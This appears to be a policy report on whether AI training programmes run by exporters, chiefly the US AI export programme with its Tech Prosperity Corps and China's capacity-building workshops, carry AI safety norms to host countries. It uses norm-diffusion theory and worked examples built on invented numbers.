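# How training AI engineers abroad shapes which safety norms spread across countries

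## What it would take for training to carry a safety norm abroad

Countries and companies that sell artificial intelligence abroad often train the people who will install, test and run it there. This training includes short courses for officials, university programmes, and certificates that a company awards to engineers who pass its exam. Diplomats usually call it capacity building, meaning help that raises another country's technical or regulatory ability. The training may also pass on opinions about which AI risks matter, how to test a system and when it is ready for use. Whether it does is a question about how norms spread between countries, which political scientists and sociologists were studying long before the current generation of AI. Below, "exporter" means the country or company that supplies the technology, and "host country" means the place where the trainees live and use it.

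Suppose an engineer at a public hospital in a host country earns a certificate from the foreign company whose cloud service the hospital uses. Months later, the hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and the director asks her how to test it. She could accept the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure. She could run the software on 500 of the hospital's own X-rays with known diagnoses and break the results down by age, sex, HIV status and X-ray machine. Or she could run it alongside the radiologists for three months without showing them its output, then compare the two sets of readings.

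What she thinks she ought to do is a matter of safety norms. A safety norm is a shared expectation among practitioners about which AI risks matter, how they must test a system, and when they may deploy it. It has three parts:

- **Views of risk.** She may worry mainly about missed diagnoses in patients unlike those in the training data, or about patient records leaving the country, or about the software going down on a busy morning.
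- **Evaluation practice.** This covers which tests count as enough, on whose data, and who runs them.
- **Acceptable deployment.** She might let the software sort the queue of X-rays for the radiologists, and yet refuse to let it send a patient home.

Engineers can learn one part of a safety norm without the others. They might learn a test for bias to pass an exam and never come to think that bias is serious, or come home worried about bias with no idea how to measure it. Students also judge a topic's importance by how much weight a course gives it, so if the exam outline gives most of the marks to installation and cost, they will conclude that testing matters less.

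Academics usually define a norm more broadly. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and stresses the sense of "oughtness" that separates a norm from other rules. It borrows the political scientist James Fearon's formula that good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C. In the hospital example, the norm would be that good engineers do not switch on a diagnostic system before testing it on local patients. A norm in this sense need not be strict or wise, so an exporter could just as well pass on the view that the vendor's own tests are sufficient.

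Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They look for evidence of the norm in how people justify their actions. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was a sign that American officials recognised the emerging norm against mines. Likewise, an engineer at the hospital who skips a local test and apologises to the director probably holds the norm, while one who runs the test because the contract requires it may not.

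### From the classroom to the hospital

For the exporter's norm to reach the X-ray software, several things have to happen in order. The exporter, often with a ministry or an employer, chooses trainees whose work will involve such decisions. The course teaches the norm, or implies it through its examples and marking. The trainee accepts the norm rather than just memorizing it for the exam. She gets a job that gives her a say over testing. She then acts on the norm, even though the test costs money and the director wants the software running by Monday. Finally, the hospital keeps the practice after she leaves, by writing it into a procedure or budgeting for it.

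The share of people who pass every step is the product of the shares who pass each step, where each share counts only those who passed all the earlier steps. The table illustrates the arithmetic for 1,000 trainees, using invented numbers.

| Step | Share who pass (invented) | Trainees left |
|---|---|---|
| Work involves decisions about AI systems | 80% | 800 |
| Course teaches or implies the norm | 70% | 560 |
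| Trainee accepts it | 50% | 280 |
| Trainee reaches a post where it matters | 30% | 84 |
| Trainee acts on it | 60% | about 50 |
| Host institution keeps it | 50% | about 25 |

None of these shares is especially low, yet only about 2.5% of trainees leave a lasting practice behind. Even if 80% of trainees got through each step, only 26% would get through them all. Improving some steps would help more than improving others. Raising the share who reach a relevant post from 30% to 60% would double the final number, while choosing every trainee perfectly would raise it only from about 25 to about 31 per 1,000 trainees.

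Counting trainees has limits, because some have more influence than others. One trainee who writes the national tender for hospital software may matter more than several hundred who operate it, and a hospital that keeps a practice will teach it to staff who never took the course. One step may also make another harder. An exporter that recruits senior officials gets trainees who already hold the relevant posts, but people who have run a department for twenty years may be harder to persuade.

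A safety norm can be lost when trained people leave. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how higher salaries and better resources draw talent away from poorer countries, and cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research migrates abroad. That figure covers elite research and is weak evidence about hospital engineers, but they face the same kind of pull. A norm can also be lost after it is adopted, if a hospital has a testing policy but doesn't run the tests. *Drilling down in norm diffusion*, a study of community-based organisations in global health, starts from a similar point about governments, that formally adopting a norm does not guarantee they will implement it.

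### Experts and professions

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that professional training does more than transfer technical knowledge. It also "actively socializes people to value certain things above others". Doctors learn to put life first, for example, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals. In another of their examples, many World Bank staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits, and so could not justify such projects as good economics. Their training influenced which new norms they would accept. Similarly, an engineer whose course treated safety as a list of measurable scores might disregard harms that have no score.

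Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, a "cascade" in which many states adopt it quickly, and internalisation, when people stop debating it. They place professional training mainly in the last stage, where it entrenches a norm that is already widely accepted. They also expect domestic influences to be strongest early on. Norms about AI testing are still in dispute, so an exporter's trainees will probably meet more argument at home than, say, army medics who learn the Geneva Conventions. The comparison is fair because the Red Cross has long helped states teach their soldiers the rules of war.

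Training has a better chance of influencing policy if its graduates form a group. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

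1. normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out how policies lead to outcomes;
3. notions of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably in the belief that human welfare will gain.

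By this standard, a few thousand holders of the same certificate are not yet an epistemic community. They have learned the same metrics and test procedures, so they probably share some notions of validity and perhaps some causal beliefs about why systems fail. But the certificate gives them no common policy aim, and many will never meet. A smaller programme that brings regulators together for some months and keeps them in touch afterwards comes closer to being one.

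In Haas's account, experts gain influence when decision-makers cannot estimate the consequences of a problem and turn to specialists to interpret it. The specialists may tell them where their interests lie, or point out the features of the problem that let them work this out themselves. Their influence lasts where they consolidate bureaucratic power, as when Mediterranean governments staffed new pollution agencies with like-minded ecologists. This is why the post matters so much in the chain above. A health ministry that has never bought diagnostic AI is uncertain in Haas's sense, and whoever works in its procurement office will interpret the risks for it.

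Haas concludes that networks of experts shape the form of particular policies, but that how far states follow the experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power. In his special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the post-war settlement found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. The evidence for the theory is also limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of the research had kept to groups of scientists and to single case studies. Engineers with a commercial certificate differ from the scientists in that research.

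The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) reached a related conclusion by studying organisations. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, they start from the paradox that managers who try to change their organisations end up making them more alike. They name three processes that cause this. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from an organisation that others depend on. Mimetic change occurs when managers are unsure what to do and copy someone who seems successful. The normative process works through the professions. People with the same training carry the same idea of proper work to different employers, and employers who hire by credential select for that idea again. On this view, two hospitals that have had no contact may test their software in the same way because their engineers took the same course.

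Shared training is one pressure towards sameness, and other pressures may push the hospitals apart. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that the 1983 article was not meant to claim that processes of convergence matter more than processes of divergence.

### What the host country does with the norm

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) proposes the concept of localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. They may frame it in local terms, graft it onto a norm they already hold, or prune away the parts that do not fit. The concept comes from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's early rulers sought out Indian ideas of kingship that raised their own authority, and kept their older beliefs about the ruler's innate spiritual energy. Acharya criticises much of the earlier literature on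 norms for treating their spread as teaching by outsiders and playing down what local people do. Accounts of training from the exporter's side tend to take a similar view, treating the host country as the place where the norm arrives.

Acharya tests the concept on two proposals that reached ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in the 1990s. One was for a regional security institution built on "common security", a norm from Cold War Europe. After some resistance, ASEAN formalised security talks among its members and anchored a new institution for the wider Asia-Pacific, modelled on its own ways of working. The other proposal, to loosen the rule against interfering in a member's internal affairs, produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the different outcomes to how well local actors could fit each norm to their existing beliefs, and whether the result would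 strengthen their existing institutions.

Localisation is more likely than wholesale acceptance where local norms are strong. The foreign norm must also leave some room for grafting onto local ones, and it must have credible "insider proponents", local people whom their audience sees as upholding local values and not as agents of outsiders. An exporter's certificate could help or hurt an engineer in that role. Her colleagues may respect the credential, or they may suspect that she is speaking for the company that issued it, especially if the same company sold the hospital its software.

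Suppose her course taught that an engineer should test the software on local patients, publish the results and stop deployment if any group does badly. The hospital might localise this norm by adding the test to the form its committee already uses to approve new medical equipment, leaving out publication, and letting the head of radiology decide what counts as doing badly. In a sense the hospital has adopted the norm, though the exporter might not recognise it. Many hospitals will have no settled habits about testing AI, which by Acharya's reasoning leaves more room to adopt a foreign practice whole. But their habits about equipment, hierarchy and patient consent may be strong.

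The wording of a norm also affects how much the hospital can change it. Zimmermann, who studied the promotion of children's rights, access to public information and a commission against impunity in Guatemala, argues that the precision of a global norm determines the leeway for local translation. An instruction to ensure fairness leaves the hospital to decide nearly everything about what that means, whereas a rule to report error rates separately for men and women leaves it little to decide.

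Policy documents on AI already show this kind of reworking. Okolo and Raji compare regional frameworks with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the Act but divides risk differently, into environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. ASEAN's 2024 guide has principles similar to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and uses three levels of risk to set how much human control a system needs. Governments and regional bodies wrote these documents, so they aren't evidence of what engineers do, but they suggest that anyone looking for an exporter's norm abroad should expect an altered version. Counting only exact copies would miss such versions, though counting every resemblance would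 overstate how far the norm had spread.

### Other routes to the same result

Even if a researcher visits the hospital and finds the engineer running the exporter's test step by step, the engineer's training may have had nothing to do with it.

The law may have required the test. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", by which EU regulatory standards spread to other countries, first in data protection and now with the AI Act. If the host country has copied a European rule on medical AI, an engineer who never left home would run the same test. Conditions of purchase can have the same effect less visibly. A development bank may lend money for the software on condition that the hospital tests it, or the vendor's warranty may lapse unless the engineer follows the vendor's procedure.

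Technical standards also spread safety norms, and their effect is easily mistaken for that of training because courses often teach to the standard. If the ministry buys only software that meets a certain standard, that standard would have shaped the testing even without the course, which merely explained it. Safeguards can also be built into the product. The X-ray software might block results for blurred images, or require a calibration run on local data before it starts. Every hospital that buys it then takes these precautions, whatever its staff believe. Okolo and Raji note that models from a few well-resourced companies become de facto standards that other countries have to use, and a default setting in such a model reaches more hospitals than any course.

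The hospital may also have imitated a famous one in the capital, an example of what DiMaggio and Powell call a mimetic process. Or the norm may have come through training from another source. Okolo and Raji mention AI Safety Asia, an organisation that teaches civil servants the basics they need to write policies suited to their own countries. An official who took both courses cannot easily say which one changed her mind.

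These channels can complement each other. A law that requires local testing achieves little if nobody knows how to do the testing, so training may determine whether the law works at all. In that case, the useful question is how much training adds where the law already exists.

### Selection effects and the comparison that would settle it

Comparing trained engineers with untrained ones would probably be misleading because of selection effects, which are differences between the groups that existed before the training began. People who apply for a course on AI are likely to differ from those who do not, employers send their more promising staff, and exporters may prefer applicants who already agree with them.

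Again with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of certified engineers test AI systems on local data and 35% of uncertified engineers do. The gap is 25 percentage points. But suppose that 50% of the certified group would have run such tests without the course, because they were the careful ones to begin with. The gap then splits in two:

observed gap = effect of training + selection effect

60 − 35 = (60 − 50) + (50 − 35) = 10 + 15

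Three fifths of the apparent success already existed when the course opened. Nobody can observe the 50%, because it describes what certified engineers would have done without the course. Researchers have to estimate it from data on other people.

Haas's special issue handled the problem by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour within one country over time, and between countries with and without active expert communities. Both comparisons help, but other factors could explain the differences they find. Over a few years, a country may pass new laws and buy new products as well as send people on courses. Countries that attract foreign experts may also differ from others in wealth, alliances or prior interest in the subject.

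A better method is to award places by lottery, for example by drawing 400 names at random from 800 qualified applicants. The winners and losers will then be alike on average in talent, ambition and prior views, and they live under the same laws and buy from the same vendors. Any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, comes from the course. Where a lottery is impossible, a researcher can compare applicants just above the entry mark with those just below it, or regions that joined the programme earlier with those that joined later. In all these designs, it is safer to compare whole hospitals than two people in the same office, because trained engineers talk to their colleagues.

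Even a clean lottery of this kind shows only whether training matters, not whether a particular exporter's view of risk has spread, because any decent course might make engineers test more. To find that out, researchers would have to compare courses. They could randomly assign applicants from the same pool to a syllabus from one exporter or another, or to the same syllabus with and without its unit on safety. They would then observe decisions that law, contract and product leave open, such as whether to test separately for patients with HIV, and ask the engineers to justify what they did. If the two groups reasoned differently, each in line with its own course, that would be strong evidence that the training carried a norm.

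Such a study would also have to be large or run for a long time. At the invented rates in the table, 400 trainees would leave lasting practices in about ten hospitals, so few that chance could obscure the result. Recording each step separately, from what the course taught to what the hospital wrote down, would at least show where the norm was lost.

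## The United States: AI export packages and volunteer technologists

The United States promotes its AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers what the government calls a "full-stack" set of products, from chips to finished applications. The Peace Corps, a federal agency that has sent American volunteers abroad since 1961, is recruiting technically skilled people to help buyers use these products, under a scheme called the Tech Prosperity Corps. A hospital in a participating country could therefore get its diagnostic software, support contract and trainer through one programme.

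### From executive order to export packages

President Donald Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he declares a policy of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. He also makes the spread of American norms an official goal, aiming to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". But he does not specify which standards or governance models he means, and the order provides for training only if "technical assistance" includes it.

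Trump put the Department of Commerce in charge of choosing the packages. The State Department is to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation that suits the deployment of American AI, and to analyse foreign rules that may make American products less competitive. Federal agencies can back the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

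The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, asked for public comments in autumn 2025 and began accepting proposals on 1 April 2026. Under Secretary William Kimmitt spoke of building the world's next AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values" in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (International Trade Administration, 2026). Applications closed on 30 June, and the agency had received 78, according to *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (International Trade Administration, 2026).

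On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia, or groups of companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American commercial diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. The consortia also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. The business-software company Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud and use either its own models or other companies'. Being on the menu does not guarantee a sale, and a consortium could apply without having a foreign buyer. Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for "on-demand" applications, which let companies seek support for one particular deal without offering the full stack.

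By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September requiring federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order gives the new term the definition of artificial intelligence already in American law (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the export programme covers the same products as before. Agencies have applied the change unevenly, and some of their web pages use both terms. The label could mislead trainees, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, while an "SI package" bought by a clinic may contain only software that types up doctors' notes.

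### What the call for proposals requires

Commerce set out its rules for applicants in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026). Each consortium must provide products or services in five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
2. data pipelines and labelling systems;
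3. AI models and systems;
4. security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

A buyer can still choose only some of the layers. The table shows how the call treats the items most relevant to safety norms and training.

| Item | Status in the call |
|---|---|
| Products or services in all five layers | Required |
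| Description of privacy and security measures, and of the cybersecurity standards they meet | Required |
| Alignment with American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones | One of four factors in Commerce's decision |
| Workforce training or capacity building | Optional |
| Evaluation of a model for accuracy, bias or dangerous behaviour | Absent |

The other three factors in the decision are compliance with the programme's rules, the potential to advance the goals of the executive order, and national security. On cybersecurity, Commerce names two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework helps an organisation plan its security work, from listing what it needs to protect to recovering after an attack. Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum safeguards for federal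 computer systems, with stricter ones for systems whose failure would do more harm. Applicants may instead use comparable frameworks that suit the target market.

At the hospital with the X-ray software, standards of this kind would prompt useful questions about who can log in, whether the hospital encrypts patient records, and whether anyone has practised restoring the backups. But the software could have all these safeguards and still miss tuberculosis in a third of HIV-positive patients.

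The call does not require applicants to evaluate model safety, and the word "safety" does not appear in it. Applicants must cover "security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems", which could include testing whether an attacker can make a model misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a document that a patient uploads. Commerce will also consider "other risk-mitigation considerations" when it assesses national security, and an official could read that phrase broadly enough to include safety. Neither passage requires applicants to report how often a model is wrong, whether it does worse for some patients than for others, or whether it has dangerous capabilities. The call names cybersecurity documents but not NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which covers reliability, safety and harmful bias as well as security.

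Leading American developers evaluate their models before release, and a host country can demand further tests before it buys. But these rules do not require a consortium to give the buyer its test results or to teach anyone to repeat the tests on local data.

Security was the main concern from the start. The administration's AI Action Plan called for deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, IAPS's explainer on the executive order). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also advised building the programme on national security standards. CNAS (2025) added that projects should fit the aims and constraints of the countries buying them.

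Workforce training is one of four optional items in a proposal, along with evidence of buyer interest, descriptions of local partners, and notes on energy and telecommunications. None of the four factors for judging proposals mentions it. Applicants generally do not have to identify local firms outside the consortium that would install the product and train its users. Commerce could therefore approve a package for hospitals without knowing who would train the staff or what they would teach. Neither the order nor the call sets a target for the number of people trained, whereas China has pledged a specific number of training places. Companies may provide some of the missing training through their own courses and certificates.

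### The Tech Prosperity Corps

The Peace Corps offers a more direct form of training. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, unveiled the Tech Prosperity Corps at the AI Impact Summit in India, and the Peace Corps (2026) launched it on 20 February. The agency argued that adoption is now the main obstacle to turning AI into economic growth and better lives, and that countries therefore need people to help them use it.

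Volunteers must be American citizens over 18 and pass medical and legal checks. According to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps* page, they should have an associate's or bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or comparable work experience. They need basic technical skills but need not have studied computer science. Volunteers could therefore range from a biology graduate with an interest in AI to a software engineer with twenty years' experience.

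Volunteers spend 12 to 27 months in the host country. The first three months are training, which leaves 9 to 24 months for work. Experienced technologists at partner companies mentor the volunteers, and the companies selling the applications may also have engineers on site who work with them. People who cannot move abroad can advise projects online for 5 to 15 hours a week.

The Peace Corps places volunteers only in countries where it already works, and only if the country has bought AI through the export programme and asked for volunteers. Volunteers may join a ministry, a regional health office, a school or a community organisation.

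In the agency's hospital example, a country buys an AI healthcare system with several tools. One turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes, others review the transcripts to inform treatment, and another handles administration. Volunteers fit the system into the hospital's routines, train medical and administrative staff, develop data and privacy protocols, and work with the staff to adapt the system to the local language.

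A careful volunteer could do the most for safety by checking how the tools handle language, because the tools depend on one another. If a patient says she cannot take penicillin and the transcription tool writes "can", the diagnostic tool will work from a false note. The volunteer could ask nurses to compare 200 notes with the recordings, separately for each language spoken at the hospital. If they found four dangerous errors, or 2%, a hospital with 150 consultations a day would produce about three dangerous notes every day. The director would then have good reason to make doctors check each note before anyone acts on it. The Peace Corps's example does not include such a check, although nothing in the scheme would prevent one.

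In June 2026 the agency had not identified its first placements. It had hoped volunteers would start work as early as autumn 2026, but that depended on sales, and Commerce did not name the first packages until mid-November. A volunteer who arrived the day after that announcement would still be in training in February 2027, so probably no one has begun regular work under the scheme. The agency promises volunteers extensive language and cultural training beforehand, but its public description of the scheme includes no curriculum on AI safety or testing models.

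### Which norms the design can carry

Norms about security and privacy have the best chance of spreading, because several parts of the programme promote them. Applicants have to describe their safeguards, Commerce weighs them, and volunteers may help a hospital write protocols to put them into practice. If the hospital still uses the protocols after a volunteer leaves, it will have kept part of a safety norm, though perhaps a localised version. An American volunteer might start from American hospitals' privacy rules, for example, and then find that local law gives patients different rights or that families expect to hear a diagnosis together.

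The programme also conveys a view of risk in which the supplier's nationality matters a great deal. Consortia may not include members, subcontractors or local partners based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that the United States applies to its adversaries. A procurement officer who works with the programme for some years could come to see foreign control as the most serious danger in an AI system. Foreign control is a real risk, but an entirely American system could still make serious errors about a hospital's patients.

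The programme is weaker on evaluation. The most relevant task the Peace Corps describes is in agriculture, where volunteers might help local offices set up ways to evaluate and refine the data used to train models. Checking data is useful, and staff could apply the habit elsewhere, but it does not replace testing the finished system, because a model trained on good data can still fail on a new camera, crop or dialect.

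The volunteers will probably convey that AI should be deployed unless someone finds a strong reason not to. The Peace Corps describes their purpose as the "sustained adoption" of American AI, and adoption is easy to count. Few agencies would report it as a success if a volunteer persuaded a hospital to stop using AI software. The State Department's work could reinforce the same message at ministry level. If a host country required every hospital to test diagnostic AI on local patients, the executive order would allow American officials either to welcome the rule as good practice or to list it among the regulations that hold back American products.

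Volunteers who work alongside hospital staff would avoid one weakness of classroom courses, which is that many trainees never get a job where the lesson applies. With the invented figures in the table above, 1,000 trainees produced about 25 lasting practices. If all the trainees worked with the AI system, and 60% of those who accept the norm had some say over testing instead of 30%, that number would rise to about 63. But the table also assumed that 70% of trainees had a course that taught the norm. If volunteers taught testing to only 10% of the staff, the number would fall to nine. What the volunteers know about testing could therefore matter more than whether their trainees are in a position to use it, so the lack of a published curriculum is a serious gap.

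The volunteers' influence will also be hard to measure because they come with the product, and its contract or on-screen warnings may prompt the same checks. If more hospitals with the same package asked for volunteers than the Peace Corps could supply, assigning the volunteers by lottery would help separate the two effects.

### Tying training to sales

Supporters of the scheme can point to a practical need. Hospitals sometimes buy software that none of their staff can configure, and staff who do not understand a diagnostic tool may trust it too much or ignore it. A volunteer who spends a year at the hospital will see problems that a vendor's two-day course would miss. The host country has to ask for the help, and the work can follow that country's priorities. In the Peace Corps' education example, volunteers align AI tools with the national curriculum and local languages. By Acharya's reasoning,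 this adaptation should help a foreign practice last, especially if local teachers or nurses adopt it and defend it as their own.

The main objection is that countries get the help only if they buy an American product. Development economists call aid "tied" when the recipient has to spend it on the donor's goods. Here the aid is a volunteer's labour, but the condition is similar. A country that picks a non-American product, or adapts a free model on its own, does not qualify for a Tech Prosperity Corps volunteer, even if its nurses need the training more.

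One reply is that volunteers who support a product can only go where someone has bought it. The Peace Corps also still runs its other programmes, so a country that declines American AI can ask for a science teacher. This reply is reasonable for installation work but weaker for general skills, such as testing a model on local patients or writing a privacy protocol, which are useful whoever made the software.

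The reply is weaker still where volunteers advise on purchases. In the education example, they help a ministry find the gaps where AI tools could have the most effect, and their findings inform what the ministry buys. An official who has never bought such tools will rely heavily on that advice, as Haas would expect. Yet the volunteer's placement depends on the export programme, her mentor may work for a vendor, and the Peace Corps suggests the developers of these applications as possible employers after her service. Even an honest volunteer may find it awkward to recommend a rival's product, or no product at all.

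Training can also make it harder for a country to change supplier. A hospital that has trained 300 nurses on one company's system has to retrain them all if it switches. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026) warns that governments worried about being locked in to American technology have little say in what the programme offers them. It cites France, which put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access to the data, and eventually moved to a domestic supplier. The article supports competing with China, and its main criticism is that the programme is a poor way to do so.

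The article recommends that, when Washington takes the lead on a deal, officials turn the foreign partner's needs into a clear request, collect bids from several American companies and let the partner choose. That would give a health ministry more control. But the article also favours supporting deals for "sticky" uses, where the cost of switching would keep the customer with American AI, and many host governments fear that kind of dependence.

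Defenders could answer that every supplier creates some dependence, and that a country that turns down an American package may end up equally tied to a Chinese one. The programme is also somewhat flexible, since buyers can take single layers and, in exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or most of the hardware for a package in its home country. These are good arguments for letting countries choose among suppliers, but they do not address whether a volunteer can say openly that a product performs badly, which is the narrower problem for safety norms.

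A volunteer who found dangerous errors in the hospital's transcripts would need to report them to someone other than the company that made the tool. The Peace Corps has its own staff in the countries where it works, and could assign one of them to receive these reports without any change to the export rules. It could also publish what volunteers learn about testing, and agree with each hospital before installation on which results would lead the hospital to stop using the system.

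## China: AI training for officials and engineers from developing countries

The Chinese government usually trains foreigners in China, often in groups of 20 to 40 for one or two weeks. It started in 1981 with the United Nations Development Programme, and since 1998 it has offered its own centrally planned courses to officials from developing countries. These dates come from *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, a study of the courses' content by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 200,000 people took part in the training between 2013 and 2018.

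The AI courses keep the older format of lectures, site visits and a certificate. The entry requirements for two Chinese AI courses in 2023 and 2024 cover only rank, age, health, English and a ban on bringing family. They include no purchase requirement, whereas a country has to buy an American package before it can ask for a Tech Prosperity Corps volunteer.

### The workshops and the 5,000 places

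At least three Chinese ministries run AI courses for foreigners. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds a series called the Workshop on AI Capacity Building. The second workshop, at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 12 to 17 May 2025, brought together 37 representatives of 35 developing countries (Zhao, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*, 2025). The third opened at East China Normal University in Shanghai on 20 October 2025, with officials from more than 20 countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai*, 2025). Peking University hosted the fourth from 7 to 12 September 2026, with representatives of 37 countries (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026).

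In September 2024 the ministry promised ten AI seminars by the end of 2025, the Chinese news portal NetEase reported. The numbered series had reached only its third workshop by October 2025, so if the ministry kept its promise, it must have counted other courses too.

The Ministry of Science and Technology runs longer courses. One took place in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026, with 21 participants from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University that supported the course, published the course's list of lectures (CGAIG, 2026). A similar 15-day course in Shenzhen drew about 20 people from eight countries, according to its host, Harbin Institute of Technology.

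China has also taken part in training abroad. On 23 January 2026, more than 100 representatives from China and Southeast Asia met in Kuala Lumpur for a training programme and seminar on advanced AI and its governance. In Xinhua's *China-ASEAN experts discuss frontier AI development, governance* (2026), the president of a Malaysian university listed ethics, cybersecurity, standards and public trust among the open questions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes speeches and round tables rather than lessons, so the event may have been closer to a conference than to the Shanghai course.

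On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (Xinhua, *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries*, 2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about forty courses of 25 people. The number is modest by Chinese standards, since the Commerce Ministry alone trained about ten times as many people a year in all subjects in 2021 and 2022. The pledge is measured in places rather than weeks of training, so a six-day workshop could use as many places as a two-month course.

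On 24 August, within weeks of the pledge, more than 30 African officials, business executives and staff of international organisations began a ten-day programme in Hangzhou covering digital governance and smart manufacturing as well as AI. The Hangzhou municipal government's *African participants explore digital technology applications in Hangzhou* (2026) calls the programme the first follow-up to the pledge.

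The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (CGAIG, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members, and the country's legislature had ratified the agreement (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, 2026).

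The ministry wants WAICO to concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building. If it does, the organisation could keep former trainees in touch with one another, which a six-day workshop cannot do. That would bring them closer to being an epistemic community in Haas's sense. In November China was still setting up the organisation, so nobody can yet judge what it will teach.

### Officials and engineers

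The organisers' announcements show that officials predominate in several courses and that some other courses are mixed, but they do not give enough information to count the officials and engineers.

The Commerce Ministry reserved its AI courses for officials. It offered 30 places in Beijing in November 2023, according to the Academy for International Business Officials' *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Its Business Application*. It offered another 25 in Nanjing in October 2024, according to Nanjing University of Information Science & Technology's *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Industry Applications for Belt and Road Countries*. Both courses set age limits of 45 or 50, depending on rank, so the trainees probably had at least ten years of work left. The Foreign Ministry also described its guests in October 2025 as government officials.

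The Science Ministry's two courses had about 41 trainees in total. Some were probably engineers, since the ministry says it wants to cultivate technical talent, but the organisers call them only "participants" and do not say how many were engineers. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China, runs an academy whose course on AI and digital trade brings together officials, business leaders and industry professionals.

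A health official could require every hospital to test diagnostic software on local patients before buying it, but a course for officials does not train the engineers needed to run the test. Engineers may learn instead from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, which have their own courses and exams. Others may take graduate degrees abroad, and two years in a laboratory will probably shape their habits more than two weeks of lectures would. A former president of Mongolia has said that his country plans to send young people to take graduate degrees in AI.

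### A two-week syllabus

Eighteen lecturers taught the April 2026 course in Shanghai, and CGAIG names 17 of them with their subjects. The table groups them under the organisers' themes.

| Theme | Lecturers named | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the four themes | 1 | Balancing development and security in China's AI governance |
| Strategy and theory | 5 | AI in the wider economy, AI and China's governance model, innovation |
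| Applications and industry | 8 | Steelmaking, healthcare, seismic exploration, machine vision, smartphones, internet services, networks |
| Standards | 1 | China's work on AI standards |
| Safety and governance | 2 | AI in public administration, information management |

Nearly half of the lecturers spoke about applications. Two lectures, 12% of those listed, were on the theme "AI safety and governance", and neither seems to have been mainly about testing. One dealt with how AI changes public administration. The other covered "emerging approaches to information management", which could mean keeping records or controlling what people read. The theme's name is also ambiguous in Chinese, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

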